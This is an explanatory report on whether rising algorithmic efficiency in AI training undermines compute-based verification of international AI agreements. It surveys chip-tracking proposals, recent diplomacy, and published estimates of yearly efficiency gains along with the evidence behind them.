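# Whether gains in algorithmic efficiency undermine compute-based verification of AI agreements

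## How an AI agreement could be checked by counting compute

Compute-based verification monitors the computing power ("compute") used in AI development to check whether the parties to an international AI agreement are complying with it. In the usual proposal, the parties cap the compute that may be used to train a single AI system, inspectors keep count of the specialised chips that provide it, and checks at data centres show what those chips have been used for. However, developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If this continues, a fixed cap will allow more capable systems each year, and a government that intends to cheat will need fewer chips to do it.

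### Training compute and the chips that supply it

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the model performs well, by multiplying and adding numbers with fractional parts. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. In an agreement, a limit in FLOP applies to the total amount of computation, however long it takes, while a limit in FLOP/s applies to the size of the machine.

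Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. All later training is called post-training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes compute, often on the same chips. Someone looking at a data center from outside therefore could not tell whether its AI chips were answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.

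AI accelerators are chips that do large numbers of these multiplications at once. Nvidia's H100, the common standard of comparison, performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the number formats usual for training. Analysts convert mixed collections of chips into "H100-equivalents" to add them up. Developers install accelerators by the thousand in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and the fast links that let many chips work on one model.

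An imagined training run shows the scale. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they manage 40 per cent of their peak rate:

10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

### Why verify, and why with compute

A government that stops its own AI developers while a rival's continue gives up an advantage, and it may suspect that the rival sees the situation the same way. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, start from the resulting risk that a party will defect. They define a verification mechanism as any process or tool that makes one party more confident that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. They focus on cheating by a well-resourced state, which is much harder to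 counter than a company cutting corners. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, stress that China and the United States might be willing to make more commitments if each could see that the other was upholding those it had already made.

Scher and Thiergart concede that inspectors would ideally assess the abilities of the finished system, since those are what make it dangerous. They suggest that a better agreement might rest on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to build or deploy. But they think AI safety is not yet understood well enough for that, so they use the size of the pretraining run instead. They claim only that it is "sometimes" a proxy for risk. Much of the trouble with compute-based verification comes from relying on this proxy.

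Compute still has advantages as a stand-in for a model's abilities. A developer can estimate it before training starts. A standard rule of thumb puts pretraining compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The imagined run would fit a model of 400 billion parameters trained on about 14 trillion tokens, and the developer would plan both numbers in advance. An authority can therefore ask for the compute estimate before training, whereas it can test a model's abilities only once the model exists.

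Chips are also physical objects, and ten thousand accelerators need a building and about 10 megawatts of power. The other ingredients of AI, algorithms and data, are information. An engineer can carry a training method across a border in their head, and no inspector can count the copies.

And very few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, name four chokepoints:

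- Almost all advanced logic chips, the processors proper, come from the factories of one Taiwanese company, TSMC.
- TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging, called CoWoS, that joins an accelerator's processor to its memory. No rival offers it at comparable scale or yield.
- Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed the processor with data fast enough to keep it busy.
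- ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns.

Inspectors at a few dozen sites could in principle count every frontier accelerator as it was made, which they could not do for software. Because the supply chain is so concentrated, an agreement would also need the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, although people usually picture it as a bargain between the United States and China.

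### Where diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, no international agreement in force requires states to count training compute or let foreign inspectors examine their chips. Governments have spent the autumn on dialogue, incident alerts and model testing.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short bulletin at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Straits Times story reposted by ChinaTechNews.com, reports that in November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. It adds that President Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The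 two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a summary on the news aggregator BigGo Finance, mentions an agreement on minimum guardrails and says Washington had tightened its curbs on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. The United States is therefore using the chokepoints against China for now, whereas a verification system would need both countries to use them together.

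Ten governments, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration in San Francisco in mid-November on safeguarding sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes its aim as combating unauthorised transfer or misuse. The declaration comes closer to chip control than anything else from the autumn, but it is an arrangement among partners. China, Taiwan and the Netherlands are not on the list of signers.

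The Paris Call of 9 November has different signatories. The text published by the Dutch government, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine governments, including France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither the United States nor China is listed. The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models and rapid alerts about serious incidents, and the developers promise to have means of shutting down models within their control. The text mentions verification once, in a list of urgent matters, and does not mention compute, chips or data centres. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French group CeSIA complained the text was too weak.

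Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. He called for credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports his suggestion that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Such a framework might one day include limits on compute, but he has not publicly asked for them. Participants at the same summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries. Scher and Thiergart argue that monitoring is easier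 when few governments hold the compute, so such pools would give inspectors more to check. However, a pool that several states share openly is an unlikely place to hide a secret project.

### The three tasks of verification

The detailed designs for compute verification are proposals by researchers. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, reviewed eight of them and grouped the measures by purpose. Their principle is that any computing capacity sufficient to break the agreement must be under control. This involves three tasks: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding unmonitored chips.

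Suppose an agreement forbids training above 10²⁵ FLOP. (The strict limits in the proposals range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.) A government that still wanted to carry out the run imagined earlier, which uses 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have to find 10,000 chips.

An operator could break the agreement using chips that the inspectors already know about, and report that they are serving customers. To catch this, the inspectors need workload verification, meaning checks that known chips ran the jobs their owner declared. They would have cameras in the building, meters on the power and network cables, and perhaps devices in or attached to the chips that report what the chips do. They would also compare the declared jobs with the total chip time available. Ten thousand chips provide 24 million chip-hours in 100 days, and at the assumed efficiency a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million. If the operator can convincingly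 account for more than 17 million, too little remains for a violation. To test the accounts, the inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared jobs on a computer that both sides trust, though Scher and Thiergart think such a computer would be hard to arrange. They see more promise in restricting the network cables. Groups of, say, 128 chips would keep fast links among themselves but have very slow links to the outside, which could carry text but not the constant exchange of data that a large training run needs. If doubts remain, the inspectors can have the chips switched off, and Koopmanschap and Barten rest their confidence on that last resort. It is sound engineering, but it depends on the host government allowing foreigners to do this, and they leave such political friction out of their analysis.

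The government could instead order 10,000 new chips and divert them. Under the regime Koopmanschap and Barten describe, monitors follow every accelerator from fabrication through testing and packaging to its place in a controlled facility. By default, the parties refuse transfers to destinations outside the regime, and production stops at any factory where chips cannot be tracked. The government would have to divert the chips somewhere along this short, closely monitored route.

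It could also use chips that it bought before the agreement and never declared. Inspectors have no list of this hidden capacity to work from, but they can search sales records and building permits, listen to whistleblowers, study satellite images and look for unexplained electricity use. A hall of 10,000 H100s is near the lower limit of what satellites can reliably detect, even when nobody tries to disguise it. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than hunt for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if all new chips are tracked, inspectors need to hunt for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins.

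### Three claims about efficiency

Suppose someone discovers a training method that gets the same result with a tenth of the compute, a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. The forbidden model now takes 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1,000 chips for 100 days, which is below the limit, so it is no longer forbidden. Nobody has cheated, and the inspectors have missed nothing. This is the sense in which *a fixed threshold loses its meaning*. Better monitoring would not help, because the problem is in the rule itself.

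The parties can respond by lowering the limit to 10²⁴ FLOP. A violation within 100 days then takes about 290 H100s instead of about 2,900, and people can smuggle or hide 290 chips far more easily. This is the basis for the claim that *chip tracking stops working*, which covers two of the tasks, tracking new chips and searching for hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the tracking of new chips to hold up fairly well as the numbers shrink, and the search for hidden ones to fail first. They call the point at which a measure stops working its enforcement breaking point. Each time the parties lower the limit, they have to search again for smaller caches, because a cache of 500 chips that was harmless under the old limit is a potential violation under the new one. This seems inconsistent with Koopmanschap and Barten's remark that the search happens only once.

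Koopmanschap and Barten doubt the remaining claim, that *checks on known chips stop working*. They argue that monitoring applies to each chip individually, so a smaller compute requirement does not by itself weaken it, although more actors could then commit a violation and enforcement would cost more. This seems right for cameras and off-switches but is less clear for the bookkeeping. With the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, the operator of the 10,000 chips had to account for about 71 per cent of their hours. At 10²⁴ FLOP the figure is 97 per cent, so a method of checking that leaves 5 per cent of the work unexplained would be sufficient at the higher limit but not at the lower one.

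Some of the three claims can be true while others are false. The threshold might need revising every year while the checks on known chips keep working for decades, or the parties might keep the threshold up to date and lose track of the hidden chips as a result. How soon any of this happens depends on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls.

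## How fast AI training is becoming more efficient

Researchers mostly estimate that AI training becomes three to twenty times more efficient each year, with margins of error wider than that range. This is hard to measure because the companies with the best methods rarely disclose how much compute their models took. Outsiders have to work from models whose size they know or can guess, and different ways of doing so give very different answers. In November 2026 OpenAI released rare inside evidence suggesting that something sped up this year, though it is not yet clear what.

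### Reading the gain off two curves

An efficiency gain is measured by comparing two training recipes. A recipe is the combination of model design, training method and data. Suppose a developer uses an old recipe to train models of different sizes, tests them on the same questions, and plots their scores against training compute, with each step along the horizontal axis representing a tenfold increase in compute. The points usually lie close to a straight line, called a scaling curve. A better recipe produces a higher line.

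Say (the numbers are invented) that the old recipe scores 50 points with 10²⁴ FLOP and 60 points with 10²⁵, while the new recipe needs only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to score 60. The efficiency gain is the compute needed before divided by the compute needed after, at equal performance:

10²⁵ ÷ (2 × 10²⁴) = 5

This factor of five is the horizontal distance between the lines, and the vertical distance is about 7 points. With 10²⁵ FLOP, the old recipe scores 60 and the new one scores 67, because each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points and a fivefold increase is 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. The developer can therefore match the old model with a fifth of the compute or train a better model with the same compute.

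Anson Ho uses this picture to explain effective compute in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), a guide for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some base year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new recipe has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the old recipe would have needed that much to perform as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of physical compute in the largest training runs at about fivefold a year and cites an annual efficiency gain of two- to sixfold. Together, these rates mean that the effective compute of the largest runs has been growing ten- to thirtyfold a year. A cap on training FLOP would stop the growth in physical compute but not the efficiency gain.

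Researchers usually observe the vertical distance, which is how much higher this year's models score than last year's. To convert points into a compute factor, they need the slope of the line, and the result is very sensitive to it. A 7-point improvement corresponds to a gain of 10^(7/10), or about fivefold, if a tenfold increase in compute is worth 10 points, but to a gain of 10^(7/5), or about 25-fold, if it is worth only 5.

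The arithmetic also assumes that the two lines are parallel, as do most published estimates. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with the size of the training run, so no single number describes it.

### Threefold a year, from 2012 to 2023

The figure people quote most often comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, along with how well each predicted the text of standard collections such as Wikipedia articles. They started from a known scaling law for the prediction error, or loss:

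L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the other letters on the right are constants. Loss falls as a model has more parameters or is trained on more text. The researchers then replaced N and D with "effective" versions that grow exponentially with the calendar date, so that a 2020 model counts as larger than a 2015 model with the same number of parameters. The growth rate that best fits the 231 models is the rate at which better methods have substituted for size. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

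"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

The study was careful and compared around 90 variants of its statistical model before settling on one. But its data stop in 2023, before the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and it leaves out post-training. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false. In Epoch AI's guide, he reports an objection from the economist Parker Whitfill that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho also gives a new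 interval for the study, recalculated on updated data, of 1.5- to 64-fold a year.

Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. It also quotes an estimate of about threefold a year, which another group derived from the prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. These figures offer only limited support because Amodei gave no method and the other estimate is based on prices rather than training compute.

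### Estimates from what models can do

Loss on Wikipedia articles is only an indirect measure of the abilities that an agreement would try to control. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a more practical measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months.

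To estimate the efficiency gain, Whitfill and his co-authors first measured how the horizon lengthens with training compute. They used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models of different sizes built with the same recipe, and found that tenfold more training compute lengthens the horizon about 2.8 times. Horizons doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Given the measured relationship, effective compute must have grown about fourteenfold a year. Physical training compute grew about fourfold a year, and the remaining factor of 3.5 is the efficiency gain.

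The 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 to 37. The upper end is so high because the slope comes from only two families, and the authors advise caution about applying it elsewhere. Still, the estimate has the advantage of including some post-training.

The 3.5 figure also comes from a period of slower progress. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. By the same formula, effective compute grows about 160-fold a year, and if physical compute accounts for a factor of five, efficiency accounts for about 30. This calculation relies too heavily on a slope measured in older and smaller models, and METR has since moved to harder tasks. Even so, there is no good reason to think the 3.5 figure still holds.

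Most benchmarks, or standard tests, become too easy within a year or two, so no single one covers a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using the tests that models had in common to work out which tests were harder. It then repeats the calculation from the invented example with real numbers. At a fixed amount of compute, leading models improved by about 0.3 units a year. The slope, taken from three families of Meta's Llama models, converts this into an efficiency gain of about sixfold a year.

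The estimates differ by model family, however. The original Llama models imply a fivefold gain, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold, and their intervals together range from no gain to fiftyfold. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to about ninefold.

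*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest serious estimate. It is by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who also co-wrote the study of verification mechanisms cited in the previous section. For each level of ability, Scher listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the required compute fell. Across models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall was 16-fold a year, and the average weighted by his confidence in each line was 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, he expected a fall of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

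Scher uses "catch-up progress" to mean the decline in the compute needed to reach an ability that some model already has. This is probably the more relevant rate for an agreement, because a government that breaks the rules may only want to match a system that exists elsewhere. Distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, can inflate this rate because the usual accounting includes the compute used to train the new model but not the stronger one.

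The method also has trouble with sparse data. Ho notes in Epoch AI's guide that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. A line through those two points implies an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times, a year. Scher's medians are far less extreme, but they come from the same kind of lines. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought its estimate was too high for several reasons, but also thought the pretraining studies' estimate of threefold a year was too low because those studies leave out distillation and post-training.

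Ho's own best guess, in the same guide, is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. It covers all training, including post-training. He says the estimate might change from day to day, and it is his own judgement, not an official Epoch AI figure. As of September, Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work on the subject, included no newer estimate of the rate.

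His guide compares GPT-3, released in 2020, with OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b. The two took about the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on a widely used test of general knowledge. Based on how scores on that test rise with compute, the improvement is equivalent to a two- to fivefold gain in efficiency each year. That is lower than his guess, but it comes from one pair of models and one test.

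### Better data or better models

A tenfold efficiency gain each year would compound to a factor of a million over six years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years apart and differ in many design details, but Ho finds it hard to see how those details could save 99.9999 per cent of the compute. He suspects that much of the gain came from better training data. If he is right, the usual term for these gains, "algorithmic progress", is partly a misnomer.

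Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on combinations of recipes and datasets from different years, such as a 2025 recipe with 2019 data or a 2019 recipe with 2025 data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they used a published model recipe that represented the public state of the art, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and a public dataset from about the same time. The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The later datasets draw on the whole web, filtered by classifiers that predict which pages will help a model learn.

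The researchers compared models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They could not use loss, because a model best predicts the kind of text it was trained on. The benchmarks gave noisier results, so they repeated runs to reduce the noise. At 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, six years of improvements in data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and six years of improvements in models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other, so they can fairly be multiplied, for a total gain of about 44 times. Measured in doublings of efficiency, about two-thirds of the progress came from data.

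This is a real experiment, which is rare in this field. The other studies analyze whatever models developers released, so they cannot show what a 2019 method would have done with 2025 data. But 10¹⁹ FLOP is a tiny amount of training. A single H100 could complete it in about seven hours at the efficiency assumed for the imagined run in the previous section. The largest runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, ten million times as much.

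Patel and Han give good reasons why the split between data and model improvements might differ for frontier models. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a great deal. A very large model can train on mediocre text without much harm, and strict filtering may even hurt it by leaving so little text that it must train on the same pages dozens of times. Many of the period's model improvements were meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, and they did little for efficiency in small runs. Both points suggest that data matter less at the frontier than in the experiment. Synthetic data, which are texts that AI systems write for training, could make data matter more, but the experiment did not include them.

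A 44-fold gain over six years is only 1.9-fold a year, well below the estimates from larger models. The gap must be partly because the experiment covers only public pretraining methods. It may also be partly due to the size of the runs, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports modest gains in small runs and much larger gains in big ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence of where the gains come from than of how fast a leading company achieves them.

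### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, as part of a proposal that companies should use shared limits on loss to pace themselves. Outsiders had never seen such a record from a leading developer.

The chart shows log-perplexity, another name for this loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to compute it from a text that the model has not seen. At each position in the text, we take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of these values. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 per cent would score 0.69, and one that gave 60 per cent would score 0.51.

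OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own software, which it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Two straight lines with a break between them fit the results well. METR left the newest point, an unreleased internal model, out of the fit. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gives to the right token therefore rose by about 2 per cent a year before the break and about 17 per cent a year after it. Standard scaling laws would have implied a slowdown, since each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last.

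The chart shows gains in effective compute, which combine better methods with bigger training runs. Raschka regrets that OpenAI did not also plot the losses against training FLOP. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed to the fall, so the chart does not establish that efficiency now improves seven times faster.

The measurement is also open to doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. That change came well before 2026, so it could more easily have distorted the slow part of the curve than the break. OpenAI concedes that the set of unseen code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out. A more basic limitation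 is that the steep part covers only about nine months of one company's models.

gw (2026), a LessWrong user, offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw recalls that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company may have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements together, and then used chips it already had for several larger runs in quick succession. Outsiders usually estimate that a very large run takes three to four months, so the five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2 would have been enough time. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have discussed it.

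A rough calculation shows that a backlog of research and a larger training run could make the curve this much steeper with no change in the underlying pace of research. Over a short stretch, loss falls by about the same amount each time effective compute doubles. If OpenAI's effective pretraining compute doubled once a year before the break, a slope seven times steeper means seven doublings a year, or a factor of about 38 over nine months. Two years of research at the old rate of threefold a year, applied all at once, would give a factor of 9, and a run four times larger would bring the total to 36. The figure of one doubling a year is a guess, and OpenAI may have done something quite different.

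The older part of the chart fits this explanation. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same pretraining loss. The science of pretraining surely advanced in that time, and the open models that Patel and Han copied kept improving. It seems more likely that OpenAI was putting its effort elsewhere, which would leave room for a sudden catch-up. If gw is right, the curve should flatten again in 2027, once the backlog of improvements is used up. If it stays steep, the research itself has changed, perhaps because AI systems now do part of it.

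OpenAI's loss departs from its trend, but the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own capability index do not depart from theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December about this mismatch. The METR researchers suggest that it could arise because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning. They present this as a hypothesis, and the note has had less review than METR's usual reports. Whatever the explanation, a sudden seven-fold jump in the pace of useful progress should have had some visible effect on the capability indexes.

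Loss also doesn't measure a large part of what training does. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and emphasised that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. In an example from *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, so a regulator watching only the loss would have seen no progress between them. But their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

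Estimates of the gains from post-training are scarce. Ho's guide lists one study that found a roughly tenfold efficiency gain from early reasoning models on two science and mathematics tests, and another that estimated gains of 5 to 30 times from individual post-training techniques. These are one-off improvements, and there isn't enough public data to estimate how often such techniques appear.

### Why the estimates disagree

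*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could accelerate itself. Tadepalli found that the rate of efficiency progress contributed more to the model's uncertainty than all the other inputs combined, and notes that existing estimates of this rate differ by an order of magnitude. Some of that variation is noise, but much of it arises because researchers measure different things.

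Estimates of efficiency gains depend on the test used. Loss on a fixed text changes slowly and is hard to game. Benchmark scores can rise because developers train for the benchmark, and a study that relies on them will then overestimate the efficiency gain. Ho thinks this calls for only a modest correction, since the models also get better at other things.

The estimates also cover different years, 2012 to 2023 for the threefold figure and 2023 to 2025 for Scher's much higher ones. On the combined benchmark scale, Ho, Denain and colleagues found that leading models had improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Bigger training runs could explain some of that speedup. It began an estimated several months before the first reasoning models, though every model in their data that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. If reasoning models made training more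 efficient, an average over the preceding decade will underestimate the current rate of efficiency gains.

Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on what a study includes. A study that covers only pretraining will miss most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. One that includes distilled models will count savings that depend on someone else having already trained a larger model. For an agreement, it may be right to count those savings, as long as such larger models exist and others can query them. If the agreement prevented anyone from building a more powerful model, there would be no stronger model to distill from.

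The studies cover training runs of very different sizes, from a few hours on one chip to the largest in the world, and nearly all assume that efficiency improves at the same rate at every size. Ho and his colleagues say they lacked the data to test this. If the assumption is wrong, a rate measured at one size will not hold at another, and some estimates that seem to contradict each other may be correct for different sizes.

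### Three rates to work with

The calculations in the following sections use efficiency gains of 3x, 10x and 20x a year. Each is someone's central estimate, so the true rate could fall outside this range. According to Ho, the error bars on published estimates run from about 1.1x to 300x a year.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed halves every | Falls tenfold in | A model that took 10²⁵ FLOP takes, a year later |
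|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (low) | 7.6 months | 25 months | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10 (middle) | 3.6 months | 12 months | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 20 (high) | 2.8 months | 9 months | 5 × 10²³ FLOP |

The low rate is the long-run average for pretraining, and the original time-horizon estimate is close to it. It would be right if the recent acceleration turned out to be temporary, or if post-training improved benchmark scores but added little real capability. Patel and Han's estimate of 1.9 is lower still, but it describes pretraining with public methods in very small runs. It would be unwise to design an agreement that assumes a state's best engineers will do no better.

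The middle rate is Ho's own guess, but he made it after reviewing all the earlier estimates, and he tried to include post-training, which most of them leave out. The ninefold figure from the combined benchmarks also supports this rate. Nothing published since February gives a firm reason to lower it, and the faster growth of time horizons suggests it may be too low.

The high rate, a factor of 20 per year, is Scher's expectation for catching up with existing models. His measured figure of 60 and the factor of about 30 implied by the latest time horizons are higher, but both depend heavily on a few lines or on a slope taken from another source. A rate of 20 would produce a gain of 8,000 in three years, and no study has observed a gain close to that size over such a period. The rate is therefore best used for one or two years at a time, to test whether a verification measure would still work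 if efficiency improved unusually fast.

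## Whether efficiency gains reach small developers

The yearly rates of efficiency gain are based mostly on large developers, whose training runs were growing several times larger each year. Inspectors looking for a hidden project worry about a developer with a few hundred or a few thousand chips and little chance of getting more. Such a developer gets the full yearly gain only if it can obtain the new methods and they help its runs as much as they help the largest ones.

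### Gains that grow with the size of the run

An efficiency gain is scale-dependent if it is small in small training runs and grows with the size of the run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only some parts of the model for each token, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. A large developer training at the higher scale would then save 75 per cent of its compute, while a very small one training at the lower scale would save 9 per cent. Applying an average rate taken from frontier models to both would wrongly assume that the small developer also gained fourfold.

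The main evidence about real methods comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues experimented on tiny models of at most 29 million parameters. They took a modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its components with older versions, one at a time. The components included the activation function, the way the model encodes word order, and the optimiser (the rule for updating parameters). Most swaps less than doubled the compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

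The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from adopting the Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. Patel and Han found a similar gap with public recipes and datasets. Their separate gains for data and models multiply to 44-fold over six years, while a direct comparison of the 2019 and 2025 combinations gives 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total.

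Gundlach and colleagues then trained a modern Transformer, an older Transformer and an LSTM at a range of sizes. Researchers commonly used LSTMs for language before 2017. The two Transformers improved with compute at almost the same rate, so the later refinements are worth about as much in small runs as in large ones. The LSTM improved more slowly. To reach an easy target, at around 10¹⁵ FLOP, the modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. For a harder target, at around 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed 29 times less. The researchers estimate that it would need about 77 times less at the run sizes of 2017.

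The gap widens because the fitted curves have different exponents. The part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. For the LSTM to keep up, its compute has to grow as the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its compute advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4.

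A developer that trained bigger Transformers every year without changing their design would appear to become steadily more efficient when compared with an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues estimate this apparent gain at about 63 per cent a year, but it would stop under a cap on the size of training runs.

They also worked out the gain from a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. This gain also grows with the size of the run. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, the extrapolated gain from all the changes since 2012 is 3,360-fold. The Transformer and the corrected rule, the two changes whose gains depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of that, measured in doublings. In runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than chips improve in a decade under Moore's law.

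These totals are sensitive to how the results are extrapolated. Ho objects in Epoch AI's guide that the experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP or below, so the researchers had to extrapolate across some five orders of magnitude. In their own sensitivity test, changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter produces totals from 485 to almost 36,000. Scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total in every version.

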